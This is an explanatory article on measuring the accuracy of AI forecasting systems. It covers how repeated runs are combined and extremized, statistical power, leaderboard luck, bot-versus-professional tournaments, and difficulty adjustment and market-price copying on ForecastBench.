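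Log-odds averaging copes better than a plain mean with runs that crash, if the software records a crash as 50%. Suppose four of five runs forecast 95% and the fifth crashes. The mean falls to 86%, but the log-odds average falls only to 91%. Leaving out the crashed run would be better still. But a single forecast of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so it overrides all the others. Murphy's agent avoids this by limiting the forecasts it submits to between 2% and 98%.

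### Why an average can be too cautious

Suppose the Kesterby bridge initially has a 50% chance of reopening on time. One run finds that the steel has arrived and raises its forecast to 70%. Another misses that news but finds that the council has booked a brass band for the reopening, and it also raises its forecast to 70%. If the two clues are independent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who knew both would forecast 84% (odds of 49 to 9), but the mean of the two forecasts is only 70%.

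If both runs had read the same story about the steel, 70% would be the right answer. The best adjustment therefore depends on how much the runs' evidence overlaps, which an evaluator can't tell from the probabilities alone. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cite work by Baron and colleagues that gives two reasons to make averaged forecasts more extreme. Forecasters can have different evidence, and individual forecasts are often too close to 50%.

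Making a forecast more extreme is called extremizing. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a number *a* greater than 1, which turns a probability *p* into

*p<sup>a</sup>* / (*p<sup>a</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>a</sup>*)

With *a* = 2, 70% becomes 84%, which is correct if two independent clues each point to 70% and the starting probability was 50%. The AIA Forecaster uses √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Its developers took this value from a theoretical paper to avoid tuning it to their test questions.

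Extremizing improved the ten-run mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain of 0.0064, compared with 0.0042 from averaging the runs. The complete system, including the supervisor, also scored 0.1076 on these questions, so it is unclear whether the supervisor improved the score once the forecasts had been extremized.

The developers think the individual forecasts were too cautious because language models hedge. One of their examples is a July 2024 question about whether a 14-year-old swimming record would still stand a month later. The model reasoned that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving a typical week, then settled on 97% to allow for unknowns. But that month included the Paris Olympics, so 97% may have been sensible. The improvement in score across the whole test is better evidence of hedging than this example, though it doesn't show how much of the caution came from hedging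 and how much from averaging.

Extremizing makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%. If an event with a forecast of 70% doesn't happen, changing the forecast to 81% worsens the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.66. The benefit also varies between models. When Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds and can also shift them, to the GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers should therefore choose the correction using older questions and check it on new ones before relying on it.

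### Bias, information and noise

In 2021, Satopää and colleagues proposed dividing forecast error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low across all questions. Information is the variation in a forecaster's probabilities that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't. A forecaster who gives the correct base rate on every question has no bias or noise, but also no information.

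Noise in this sense can be the same in every run, as when a model consistently overreacts to celebrity endorsements in election forecasts. Averaging removes only the noise that differs from run to run.

Turtel and colleagues applied this split to the models they trained under five proper scoring rules. The method assumes forecasts come from normally distributed hidden signals, so the three parts are estimates. The table shows how much each part improved the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. Negative numbers mean noise increased.

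| Rule used in training | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

Log and Brier training each improved the score by about 10% in total, but Brier training added more information and log training removed more noise. That difference remained when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training.

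A noisier but better-informed model should gain more from averaging, and the Brier-trained model did gain more than the log-trained one. Taking the median of five runs improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038, to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's by 0.0026, to 0.1627. The untrained model's score improved the most, by 0.0073.

The number of runs affected the ranking. With one run per question, the log-trained model came fourth of the five at 0.1665, behind the Beta(2,8), spherical and Brier versions, which scored between 0.1653 and 0.1655. With the median of five runs, it came second, behind the Brier version. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer choosing between the models could choose differently depending on which table they read.

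### More runs, or more models?

Repeated runs of one model settle on that model's average forecast, including its mistakes. A second model may make different mistakes, and averaging the two can cancel some of them. The variance identity shows how different they need to be. For two models with Brier scores *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>, the mean of their forecasts scores

(*B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub>)/2 − *D*/4

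where *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. Suppose two models each score 0.170 and a stronger one scores 0.160. The weaker pair beats the stronger model only if *D* is greater than 0.04, which means that their forecasts typically differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Peng and colleagues looked for such pairs in ForecastBench data. They compared 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and supplied information, in 16 groups that had answered the same questions. They combined forecasts using weights learned from separate training questions rather than a plain average. In 11 of the 16 groups, some pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, and in all 16 the best pair came within 5% of its score. Adding more models didn't reliably help.

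Each group had about 70 pairs. If the winning pair was the one with the best score on the test questions, some of its success was probably luck. The strongest single forecaster had a similar advantage, since Peng and colleagues identified it by its test score, but it was picked from fewer candidates.

Models from different companies can share the same weakness. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four models from four developers identical search results for 144 prediction-market questions. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244 and averaged 0.225. The mean of their forecasts scored 0.219 and the median 0.215. Combining the forecasts was better than picking a model at random, but about the same as using the best model. Market prices did better, at 0.176.

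The main problem seems to have been missing information. Tao and colleagues had a model diagnose the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts the forecasters hadn't seen as to facts they had misread. On a question about one album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of 46,000 units or fewer, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Averaging forecasts based on those projections probably wouldn't have produced one close to the market's.

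Using several search services might therefore help more than using several models. In the same study, switching one model between four services changed its score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by up to 0.027. One poor service caused most of the difference between services, and the study didn't test averaging forecasts across services. But about four in five of the web addresses found came from only one service, so forecasts made with different services could draw on largely different sources.

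### Which score to report

The single-run score describes the accuracy someone can expect when they ask a chatbot once. If a product averages ten runs, its users get the accuracy of the ten-run mean. Both scores are useful, and an evaluator who has collected ten runs can report both without running the model again. The best estimate of the single-run score is the average of the ten runs' scores, which is less noisy than the score of any one run.

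A report should also give the number of runs. If one system's ten-run mean competes against another's single run, the first has an advantage that was worth 0.004 in the AIA test and 0.010 with GPT-5.1. That is larger than many of the differences between models on a leaderboard. The correction for unequal numbers of sampled answers also works for stated probabilities, if the runs are independent:

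score with *M* runs ≈ score with *K* runs + σ²(1/*M* − 1/*K*)

For the AIA Forecaster, σ² was about 0.0047 on the ForecastBench questions, so five runs should score about 0.1145, compared with 0.1140 for ten.

Whether the extra 0.0005 is worthwhile depends on the cost. Murphy paid about $250 for five runs on each of 400 questions, or about 12.5 cents per run. The bill would have been about $1,000 without reusing text that the provider had already processed. At 12.5 cents per run, going from five runs to ten adds about 63 cents per question. A hedge fund might readily pay that, but a company running a free chatbot for millions of users probably wouldn't.

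Scoring only the best run, chosen after the outcome is known, measures neither the single run nor the system. If a model's runs give 10%, 30% and 80%, the best one gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.04 if it does, so the model looks excellent either way. A model that gave 0% in half its runs and 100% in the other half would look perfect on every question, although its runs would score 0.5 on average, twice as bad as always giving 50%. A system can legitimately choose among its runs before the outcome is known, but that is much harder. When the AIA supervisor chose this way, its chosen forecasts scored 0.1191, against 0.1199 for forecasts picked at random.

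## How many questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Every published score comes from one set of questions and one set of runs, and changing either would have given a different score. An evaluator needs to know how large those differences are before treating a gap between two models as a difference in skill.

### Why more runs can't replace more questions

Across ten runs, the model gave the Kesterby bridge an average 30% chance of reopening in February. If the bridge does reopen then, a thousand more runs won't show whether the forecast was poor or the 30% chance came up, because the question's difficulty and outcome affect every run alike.

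Let τ² be the variance between questions in a model's long-run average score, and ω² the typical variance between runs on the same question. Averaging *R* independent runs leaves run noise of ω²/*R* on each question, and averaging *n* independent questions divides the total by *n*:

variance of the mean score = (τ² + ω²/*R*) / *n*

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and the mean over an unlimited supply of similar questions. Extra runs shrink only ω²/*R*, so they cannot bring the standard error below τ/√*n*.

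*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) provides data for a rough estimate of τ. Human experts had a mean Brier score of 0.157 on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.0189. Multiplying the standard error by √157 gives a spread of about 0.24 per question. The spread is wide because the scores are lopsided. The median was only 0.0225, and a minority of bad misses raised the mean.

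Run-to-run variation is usually smaller. The AIA Forecaster's stated probabilities typically varied by 7 percentage points between runs. A small change in a probability changes the Brier score by about twice the forecast's error times the change, so with a typical error of 0.34, the score varies by about 2 × 0.34 × 0.07, or 0.05.

With a question spread of 0.24 and a run spread of 0.05, the standard errors are:

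| Questions | Runs per question | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0245 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0241 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0240 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0078 |

### Two models on the same questions

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and averages the differences, which cancels much of the shared difficulty and luck.

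Suppose one model gives a 30% chance that the bridge reopens in February and another gives 25%. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.56 if it reopens, and 0.09 and 0.06 if it doesn't. The outcome changes each model's score by 0.4 or more, but it changes the difference between the two scores by only 0.10.

If two models answer the same questions, and their scores each have a spread of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.9, the differences between their scores have a spread of 0.24 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.11. If the models answered separate questions, that spread would be 0.34. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the spread, so giving both models the same questions reduces it tenfold here.

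Small gaps still take a lot of questions. Say one model is truly better by 0.01 and the paired differences have a spread of 0.2. The standard error is then 0.2/√*n*. By the usual convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when two models are equally good. The true gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,500

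Even then, the test would miss the gap about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real gap the test's power, and often aim for 80%. To reach 80%, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so *n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.01)², or about 3,100 questions.

The table gives the number of questions needed for 80% power.

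| True gap in Brier score | Spread of differences 0.1 | Spread of differences 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 780 | about 3,100 |
| 0.02 | about 200 | about 780 |
| 0.05 | about 30 | about 125 |

It takes fewer questions to tell two models apart when their forecasts mostly agree, because the difference between their scores varies less from question to question. When Turtel and colleagues compared Brier training with no training on 965 questions, the interval around the improvement (0.012 to 0.031) implied a spread of about 0.15 in those differences. With that spread, their test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.014, but the best four training rules differed by only 0.003.

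Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they do find. With 100 questions and a spread of 0.2, a gap has to reach 0.039 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.01, only about 8% of such tests will find a significant difference. About one in eleven of those significant results will favor the worse model, and the rest will overstate the gap by a factor of about four or more.

Extra runs are more useful in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the question noise but none of the run noise. If the differences have a spread of 0.08 across questions and each model has a spread of 0.05 across runs, going from one run each to ten reduces the number of questions needed by about 40%, and further runs reduce it only slightly more.

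### When one election settles twenty questions

The formulas above count a question as new evidence only if its outcome is independent of the others. Twenty questions about tariffs, judges and cabinet posts may all depend on who wins one election. If the scores within a group of *m* linked questions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

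independent ones. A test of 200 questions in ten groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, is worth about 19 independent questions, and its standard error is more than three times what a simple count suggests.

A bootstrap can allow for this. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Each drawn question keeps both models' scores from all their runs. If questions are linked, the evaluator draws whole groups of them instead of single questions. The evaluator then recalculates the gap between the models, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval for the gap. With only ten groups, though, the interval is itself unreliable, because resampling adds no new information.

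Metaculus treats related questions differently in its FutureEval tournaments for forecasting bots, giving some of them less weight. When Ben Wilson of Metaculus removed the weights from the spring 2026 results, the same ten bots remained in the top ten, and only the eighth and tenth swapped places.

### Intervals that leave out the runs

Turtel and colleagues' test had five runs on each of 965 questions, which gave 4,825 forecasts but only 965 outcomes. Given the spreads in the first table, treating the forecasts as independent would make an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

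An evaluator can also leave out run noise entirely by holding one set of forecasts fixed and simulating only how the questions might have turned out. If the difference between two models has a spread of 0.08 across questions, and each model has a spread of 0.05 across runs, the interval will be about 25% too narrow. It describes only those particular forecasts, and a fresh set from the same two models could differ by more.

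Resampling by question avoids this mistake if each question had its own independent runs, because the differences between questions already include the run noise. But some variation affects all questions at once. Turtel and colleagues' three Brier-trained models differed only in their random seed, yet they got different scores, and resampling the questions for one model would not reveal that variation. The evaluator has to repeat the training, or whatever other step introduced the shared variation, and include the results in the interval.

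### The leader's luck

Even if all 173 bots in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament had been equally good, one would still have come first. Assuming that luck is independent across bots and follows a normal distribution, each bot would have a 0.4% chance of scoring more than 2.65 standard errors above the average. The chance that none of the 173 does so is 0.996<sup>173</sup>, or about 50%. Over many such contests, the leader's score would average about 2.7 standard errors above the true value. That would count as highly significant in a test designed for two models chosen in advance.

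The bots in that tournament differed in skill. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that the winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points on a scale where zero is the average entrant. The top ten bots' intervals were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2. If all 173 bots were equally skilled, the luckiest would be expected to average only about six points.

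The averages of the top ten bots, however, ranged only from 13.2 to 18.9, a gap of 5.7 points. The averages of ten equally good bots would typically span about 3.1 standard errors, or 6.7 points. Selecting the ten for their high scores narrows their range somewhat, but the results still give little reason to think that the first was better than the tenth.

Bots that answer few questions have the noisiest averages, so they are more likely to land near the top or bottom of a ranking by average score. One bot's average would have put it in the top five after only 51 questions. FutureEval ranks bots by total score instead, which put that bot in 41st place.

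The same problem arises when trying to find out why some bots do better than others. Metaculus surveyed the bots' developers and tested whether 33 features of their systems were linked to performance. Four had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a link at least that strong would appear by chance less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 33 tests on average, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

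Choosing the best bots on one set of questions and testing them on another keeps lucky scores from biasing the comparison. If 173 bots were equally good, the ten with the highest scores would still average about two standard errors above their true level. That advantage would disappear on new questions. Metaculus therefore picks its team of the ten best bots using questions that the professionals don't answer, then compares the bot team with the professionals on questions that both answer. In spring 2026, two of the ten bots chosen this way were outside the top ten on the full set of questions.

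Analysts also have to set the rule for choosing the team before they see the results, or they could try several rules and keep the one that gives the most flattering result. Wilson and Bash simplified the rule for the early 2025 season and fixed it before the results were known.

### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

Metaculus asked 327 questions in the spring 2026 season, which ran from January to mid-April. It opened one every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 100 of the questions, drawn largely at random, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, including one of those 100, which left 297 overall and 99 for comparing the teams.

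Outside developers built 111 of the bots. Metaculus runs the rest, and most of those use the same prompt with different models. Each of its bots forecasts five times and submits a combined forecast, which removes most of the run-to-run noise before scoring. Metaculus forms a team forecast by taking the median of the members' probabilities, or the average of their distributions if the question asks for a number.

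On a question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of −1.25 therefore means that, on a geometric average, the bots gave the actual outcomes about 1.2% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −20 means about 18% less.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
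| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval there follows from the reported p-value of 0.935.

A constant gap of about 15 points fits the intervals for all of the first four seasons, even though the bots appear to decline over that period. The improvement by spring 2026 is much clearer, at about four standard errors. Some of it could reflect different questions, since the seasons can't be paired. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is also less precise, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

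The spring interval implies a spread of about 18 points per question. If the Pros' true advantage is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,700 shared questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a season every four months. At 99 questions a season, collecting that many would take more than five years.

The Pros did outscore the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But counting wins isn't a proper way to score probabilities. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 99% will outscore one who says 90% by 9.5 points when it happens, and fall 230 points behind when it doesn't. The forecaster who says 90% does better on average but wins only 10% of the time. In the spring tournament, many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros',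 which brought the average difference in score close to zero.

Splitting the results by question type leaves even less evidence for each score. The bot team scored −2.5 on 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions. It scored 3.5 on numerical questions, where spiked distributions can add points without skill.

Among the house bots, the version of GPT-5.1 with more reasoning scored highest, at 11.3, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 8.9, but their intervals overlap widely. Wilson found stronger evidence that more reasoning helps. In all eight pairs where Metaculus ran the same model at two reasoning levels, the higher level scored better. If reasoning level made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen once in 256 tries. But all eight pairs answered the same questions, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

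Adding bots to the team helped only up to a point. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. A team of four did best, but the differences among the smaller teams were mostly noise, so four is not necessarily the best number for the next season. Larger teams did worse because each added bot ranked lower than the last. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

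Neither 2026 season shows that the bots and the Pros are equally good. The summer interval is consistent with the bots giving the actual outcomes anywhere from about 6% less probability than the Pros to about 6% more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes humans and AIs as in "a statistical dead heat" after an AI came third in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. That is too few questions to establish either a narrow lead or a tie. The same caution applies to any claim of parity, including that of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), though ForecastBench has many more questions.

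### A World Cup with 8,736 forecasts

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast every match of the 2026 men's soccer World Cup. The models gave the probability of a win for each team and of a draw after 90 minutes. Each model forecast each match at three times before kickoff, with and without web search, and with each of two prompts. That produced 8,736 forecasts, but there were only 104 match results to score them against.

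Schröder and colleagues used the match as the unit of evidence, calculating one score difference between the two models per match for each comparison. They then reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences and recalculated the average, repeating this 10,000 times. If two models are equally good, it shouldn't matter which score is subtracted from which, so the real average should be typical of the recalculated ones.

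The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.546 for Mistral Large. These scores add up the errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast that gave each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. None of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly after a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on. GPT-5.5 and Mistral came closest to a significant difference, with a corrected p-value of 0.055. Their uncorrected p-value must have been about 0.003, so anyone who had planned to compare only those two would have reported a clear win for GPT-5.5.

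Gemini led Mistral by more than GPT-5.5 did, but its lead was further from statistical significance, probably because the difference between Gemini and Mistral varied more from match to match.

Web search had a detectable effect, improving the average score from 0.535 to 0.512, a gain of 0.023 (interval 0.004 to 0.040, corrected p = 0.045). This gain is smaller than the gap between the best and worst models, but averaging over all seven models and both prompts removes much of the noise. The differences between scores with and without search had a spread of about 0.09 per match, compared with about 0.40 for Gemini's own scores. The effect of searching may be larger than 0.023, since the models searched in only 84.5% of the cases where they could.

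The intervals may still be somewhat too narrow. Schröder and colleagues resampled matches individually within the group and knockout stages, but each finalist played eight matches. If every model underrated the same team, their errors on its matches would be correlated. The study also covers a single tournament, and the results might differ in a league season.

### Scoring before the outcome is known

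Collecting thousands of resolved questions takes time. Proxy scoring avoids the wait by scoring each forecast against other forecasters' combined forecast instead of the outcome. Himmelstein (2021) credits the idea to work on human forecasters by Witkowski and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) applies this method to language models. It combines the other models' forecasts, moves the result further from 50%, and scores a model by how far its own forecast is from that number. If four other models give an event 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%, the average of their log-odds corresponds to 70%. Multiplying that average log-odds by √3, the AIA Forecaster's factor, raises the forecast to 82%. A model that says 75% then has a squared error of about 0.005, and one that says 40% has an error of about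 0.18.

Proxy scoring removes the luck of the outcome. Scored against the actual outcome, the 75% forecast would get a Brier score of either 0.06 or 0.56. Hege and Kutyniok found that proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on existing data, varied much less over time, and predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did. How the forecasts were combined mattered a great deal. Plain means and medians sometimes worked poorly, while averaging log-odds and then extremizing worked consistently.

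A proxy score's weakness is that it rewards agreement with other models. In Tao and colleagues' study, every search service returned album sales projections that were far too low. If the other models' combined forecast for high sales is 10%, a model that finds better information and forecasts 90% gets a proxy error of 0.64 and ranks last. If the album then sells well, that model has the best Brier score, 0.01, compared with 0.81 for the combined forecast.

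Such shared mistakes may be common. In the World Cup study, the models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging all seven models improved on the typical member by only 0.005. Proxy scores can also correlate strongly with real scores across many models mainly because they separate weak models from good ones, so a strong correlation doesn't show that they can rank the best few. They are most likely to be wrong about a model that knows more than the others. A developer could use proxy scores to discard poor versions quickly, then test the remaining ones on real outcomes.

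## Are models and humans compared on equal terms?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system came from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also qualified. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and answered none of the same questions as these systems, so the finding depends on how the institute compares scores on different questions.

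### Adjusting for difficulty

Each ForecastBench round has 250 "dataset" questions, generated from public statistics such as stock prices and counts of riots, and 250 "market" questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The two halves count equally. Some questions are much harder than others, so the institute adjusts every Brier score for difficulty, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

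On a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a raw score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from the benchmark's public data. On the 57 market questions from the human round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own set of later questions.

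For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. The institute can compare the difficulty of old and new questions because some language models answered both. Suppose the superforecasters average 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older model averages 0.13. On the 2026 questions, the older model averages 0.18 and a new one 0.15. The superforecasters' raw score is 0.05 better than the new model's, but both beat the older model by 0.03, so their adjusted scores are equal.

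That conclusion assumes that the older model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. Its training data will be two years more out of date, which probably makes its forecasts worse and so makes the new model look better than it is. ForecastBench limits the problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The old and new models then have to be compared indirectly, through several models released between them, and each step adds some error.

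The market adjustment can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are, because Dominus found that they tend to do better against the price when it is close to 50%, and some sets have many such questions. For the superforecasters' questions, the estimated correction was only 0.0006. In the institute's own simulations, difficulty-adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Adjusting for difficulty is far better than ignoring it, but it can't replace having everyone answer the same questions.

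The leaderboard reports results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. On a single question the index is the linear score, which rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster's actual belief, although they call it strictly proper. Averaging the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the root makes this distortion negligible.

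Index values are comparable only if they come from the same day. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The index fell because the conversion from adjusted score to index adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen.

### What a p-value of 0.41 means

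The institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that they are equally accurate. The xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and DeepMind's had 0.14.

A high p-value can mean that the true gap is small or that there is too little data to detect it. Dominus's intervals for the market questions, which help distinguish these cases, run from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. Because the two answered different questions, their errors are roughly independent, and Cassi's lead of 0.0047 has a 95% interval from about −0.020 to 0.029. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by about 0.016 a year. So on market questions, Cassi's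 system could be anywhere from more than a year of progress behind the superforecasters to more than a year ahead.

To show that two forecasters are equally good, an evaluator chooses the largest gap that would be unimportant, such as 0.01, and shows that the whole interval for the difference between their scores lies within that gap in either direction. The market questions can't yet show this, however many Cassi answers, because the superforecasters answered only 57, which alone leaves their score uncertain by about 0.017 either way. The results are still evidence against a large human lead, and the institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming humans.

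### Who the humans were, and how they worked

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, published later in July, objects that the institute compared improving models with human performance measured two years earlier. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

Comparing models with old human forecasts isn't unfair in itself, since the superforecasters' skill in 2024 is reasonable evidence of their skill now. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the dataset questions were new to the humans, whereas AI developers have since been able to study the templates and data sources. Superforecasters working today could also use AI.

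Good Judgment's other main objection is that the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure, largely alone and with little updating. The company normally assigns at least 16 people to a question and has them discuss it and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. ForecastBench therefore can't show whether AI matches superforecasters at their best. But an AI system could easily revise its forecasts every day too, so allowing updates wouldn't necessarily favor the humans.

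A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results complained that the comparison was unfair to the models because it set a single model's forecast against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. About eight superforecasters answered each question, according to the *AIA Forecaster* report. The human score also depends on whether the answers are combined by median or mean. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 with the median and 0.1123 with the mean, and members of the public scored 0.1450 and 0.1586.

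That complaint was fair for the basic models of 2025, which answered without access to news, but it hardly applies to the leading entries. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave Grok search tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system searched for evidence, combined forecasts from two models and had another model review the reasoning. Comparing eight runs with eight people still may not be equal, because runs of one model probably share more mistakes than people do.

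Statistical corrections can also make the comparison unequal. The AIA developers extremized their system's forecasts, moving them further from 50%, so they tried the same correction on the superforecasters' medians. Their system still scored better, even against the amount of extremizing that gave the humans their best score, though its lead over the uncorrected medians was not statistically significant.

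Companies can also enter several systems, while the superforecasters have one entry. In March 2026, four DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. The best of several entries tends to have been lucky, like the leading bots in FutureEval, and a p-value calculated as if someone had picked that entry in advance doesn't account for the luck.

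A new human round could settle several of these arguments. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles instead of a yes-or-no probability, but neither appears to have led to published results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still relies on the July announcement. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier the institute tested models on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Models that match humans on yes-or-no questions may therefore not match them on other kinds.

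### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on these questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues concluded that it was copying the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

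Running a model with and without the market price is a better test for copying than correlation, because two good forecasters who work separately will often agree. Dominus compared the institute's own model runs on identical market questions. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so almost all the models' apparent skill came from the price, and their changes to it slightly lowered the score.

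Dominus then tested 527 entrants against the price they were shown. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Before the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) looked clearly better than the price. Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

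The superforecasters saw the market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But a system with web access can look up a newer price on the day it submits, so the information was not identical. If the forecast from Cassi's system differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

Giving a model the market price is sensible if the goal is an accurate forecast. But the resulting score is misleading as evidence of how the model would do on a question that has no market, such as when the Kesterby bridge will reopen. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The model's forecasts evidently contained useful information that the price did not, unless some of the outcomes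 had leaked.

A model can also add information when its score is worse than the market's. On 1,610 harder questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a blend of the two with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106.

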